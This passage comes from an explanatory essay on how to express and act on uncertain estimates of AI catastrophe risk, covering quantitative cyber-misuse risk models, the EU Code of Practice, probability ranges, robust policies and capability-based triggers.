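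Ngo suggests that the best way to report such beliefs is probably "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which has the same form as a confidence triplet. In practice, he says, people often count the Z% against whichever side they think has the burden of proof. Suppose two people agree on 30% for catastrophe, 20% against and 50% unknown. One thinks that people who predict catastrophe have to prove it, and reports a 30% chance of catastrophe. The other thinks that people who promise safety have to prove it, and reports 80%. A government that compared the two numbers would see a large disagreement about AI, although the two people disagree only about who has the burden of proof.

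Ngo advises people to describe their models, for example by saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive", or to label a number as their view before allowing for unknowns. A commenter objected that many of these disputes are about how much uncertainty is justified, not just misunderstandings. That seems right for policy, because two people who understand each other perfectly can still treat the 50% differently when they vote.

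### Breaking the harm into steps

Instead of asking for one probability of catastrophe, analysts can divide a particular harm into steps and estimate each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this, which they developed on cyberattacks. They multiply four quantities:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

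For example, suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The damage would average $100 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the chance of success to 15%, the damage triples to $300 million. The method further divides the chance of success into steps, such as gaining access to a network. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.

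Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of these risks. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. Nine human experts estimated the inputs to one risk model, and language models simulating experts estimated the inputs to the other eight. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test problems became harder. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

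This approach answers part of Cosmos Institute's complaint, because people can check some of the estimates against real events and correct them. One model predicts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve all the problems in a particular test. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

The unsupported judgement is now in the individual steps. No data show how solving a test problem changes the number of criminals who attempt an attack, so the experts have to guess. Small errors also multiply. If each of five factors is 1.5 times too high, the result is 7.6 times too high. The method assigns zero probability to routes the model leaves out, and its developers warn that it probably underestimates rare, enormous losses, which matter most to people worried about catastrophe. It also has no starting point for estimating loss of control, because there is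 no earlier rate of people losing control of AI systems.

The developers considered sets of probabilities and Dempster-Shafer theory, which they thought represented lack of knowledge cleanly. But they chose ordinary probabilities in a network of linked events, partly because calculations with the other methods can be demanding.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines nuclear power, aviation and three other industries, all of which combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain failures. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for advanced AI, because developers train it on data instead of designing each part. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to build risk models, independent experts could audit them, and regulators could compare the results with a limit on risk. They leave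 the limit to policymakers, because a risk model can't determine how much risk a society should accept.

### What European rules require

The European Union already asks developers to consider probabilities. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Article 56 of the EU's AI Act calls for codes of practice that cover how to assess and manage systemic risks, taking their severity and probability into account. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply. The systemic risks it covers include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

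Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, the research centre that published Lohn's brief on belief functions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the code requires them to quantify both. But the code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can comply without giving any percentages. The code doesn't call for an overall probability of human extinction.

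This flexibility avoids false precision, but a developer still has to decide what counts as "moderate", and two developers could use the word for very different risks. Outsiders would notice the difference more easily if both gave numbers.

### Ranges, and policies that suit many estimates

Experts could give a range of probabilities and say how good the evidence behind it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies if one deserves more confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them, both of which reduce the confidence the forecasts deserve.

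Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell for how fully an analysis describes uncertainty. The first level names the hazard, and the next three give the worst case, plausible upper limits and a best estimate. The fifth is a curve of the probability of losses of each size, and the last is a family of such curves, which can show how far the experts disagree. A government that saw only an average curve might not notice that half the experts expected almost no risk and the other half a great deal.

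Someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include and how weak evidence should affect policy. "Between 1% and 30%, with weak evidence" could justify waiting for better evidence before acting, or stopping AI development until better evidence arrives. A government could demand stronger evidence for expensive, permanent measures than for cheap, temporary ones, but that is also a decision about the burden of proof.

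Governments could instead choose policies that work whatever the probability is. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Cosmos Institute suggests funding a mixture of approaches, starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and setting thresholds for observable harm. It says governments prepare for pandemics this way, without a headline probability for the next one.

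Suppose a government proceeds with a technology but requires companies to report accidents. Reporting slightly improves everyday safety, which raises the payoff without a catastrophe from 10 to 10.1. It also slightly limits the damage from a catastrophe, which raises the payoff in that case from −100 to −95. Proceeding with reporting is therefore better than proceeding without it, whatever the probability of catastrophe. But if that probability is 30%, proceeding with reporting has an expected payoff of about −21, compared with 0 for halting.

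A policy can be better than doing nothing whatever the probability of catastrophe and still be far too weak if the risk is high. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible rules out expensive precautions. To decide whether to accept that, a government has to judge whether the high estimates deserve any weight, which it had hoped to avoid.

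### Triggers

AI companies mostly manage serious risks with triggers, which are commitments to add protections when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. A trigger doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of catastrophe in advance. Murray and colleagues object that triggers are based on ability instead of risk, so nobody can say how much the added protections reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Triggers can also miss dangers that arise when several abilities combine. The EU's Joint Research Centre proposes testing models' safety as well as their abilities.

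A trigger can depend on what people have observed or on what they expect. Suppose a company promises to add protections once it sees AI greatly accelerate its research or expects this to happen. Its expectations about future models could then trigger the promise, even if its current models have not had that effect.

A trigger based on observations is easier to check than one based on forecasts, but the warning may come too late. Forecasts allow more time to act, but "we expect" could mean a probability of 90% or one just above 50%, and a cautious company might act at 10%. Unless a company states the probability it uses, outsiders can't tell whether it has followed its own rule.

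Numerical probabilities are easier to defend for AI progress than for extinction, because people can score forecasts of progress within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting of this kind, although they warn that a milestone can be too narrow to matter. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96% that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They agree with that forecast, but the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is a poor guide to AI's effects outside the exam room. A government could write a policy trigger that is easy to forecast and check, and still have to judge whether reaching it means that a catastrophe is any closer.
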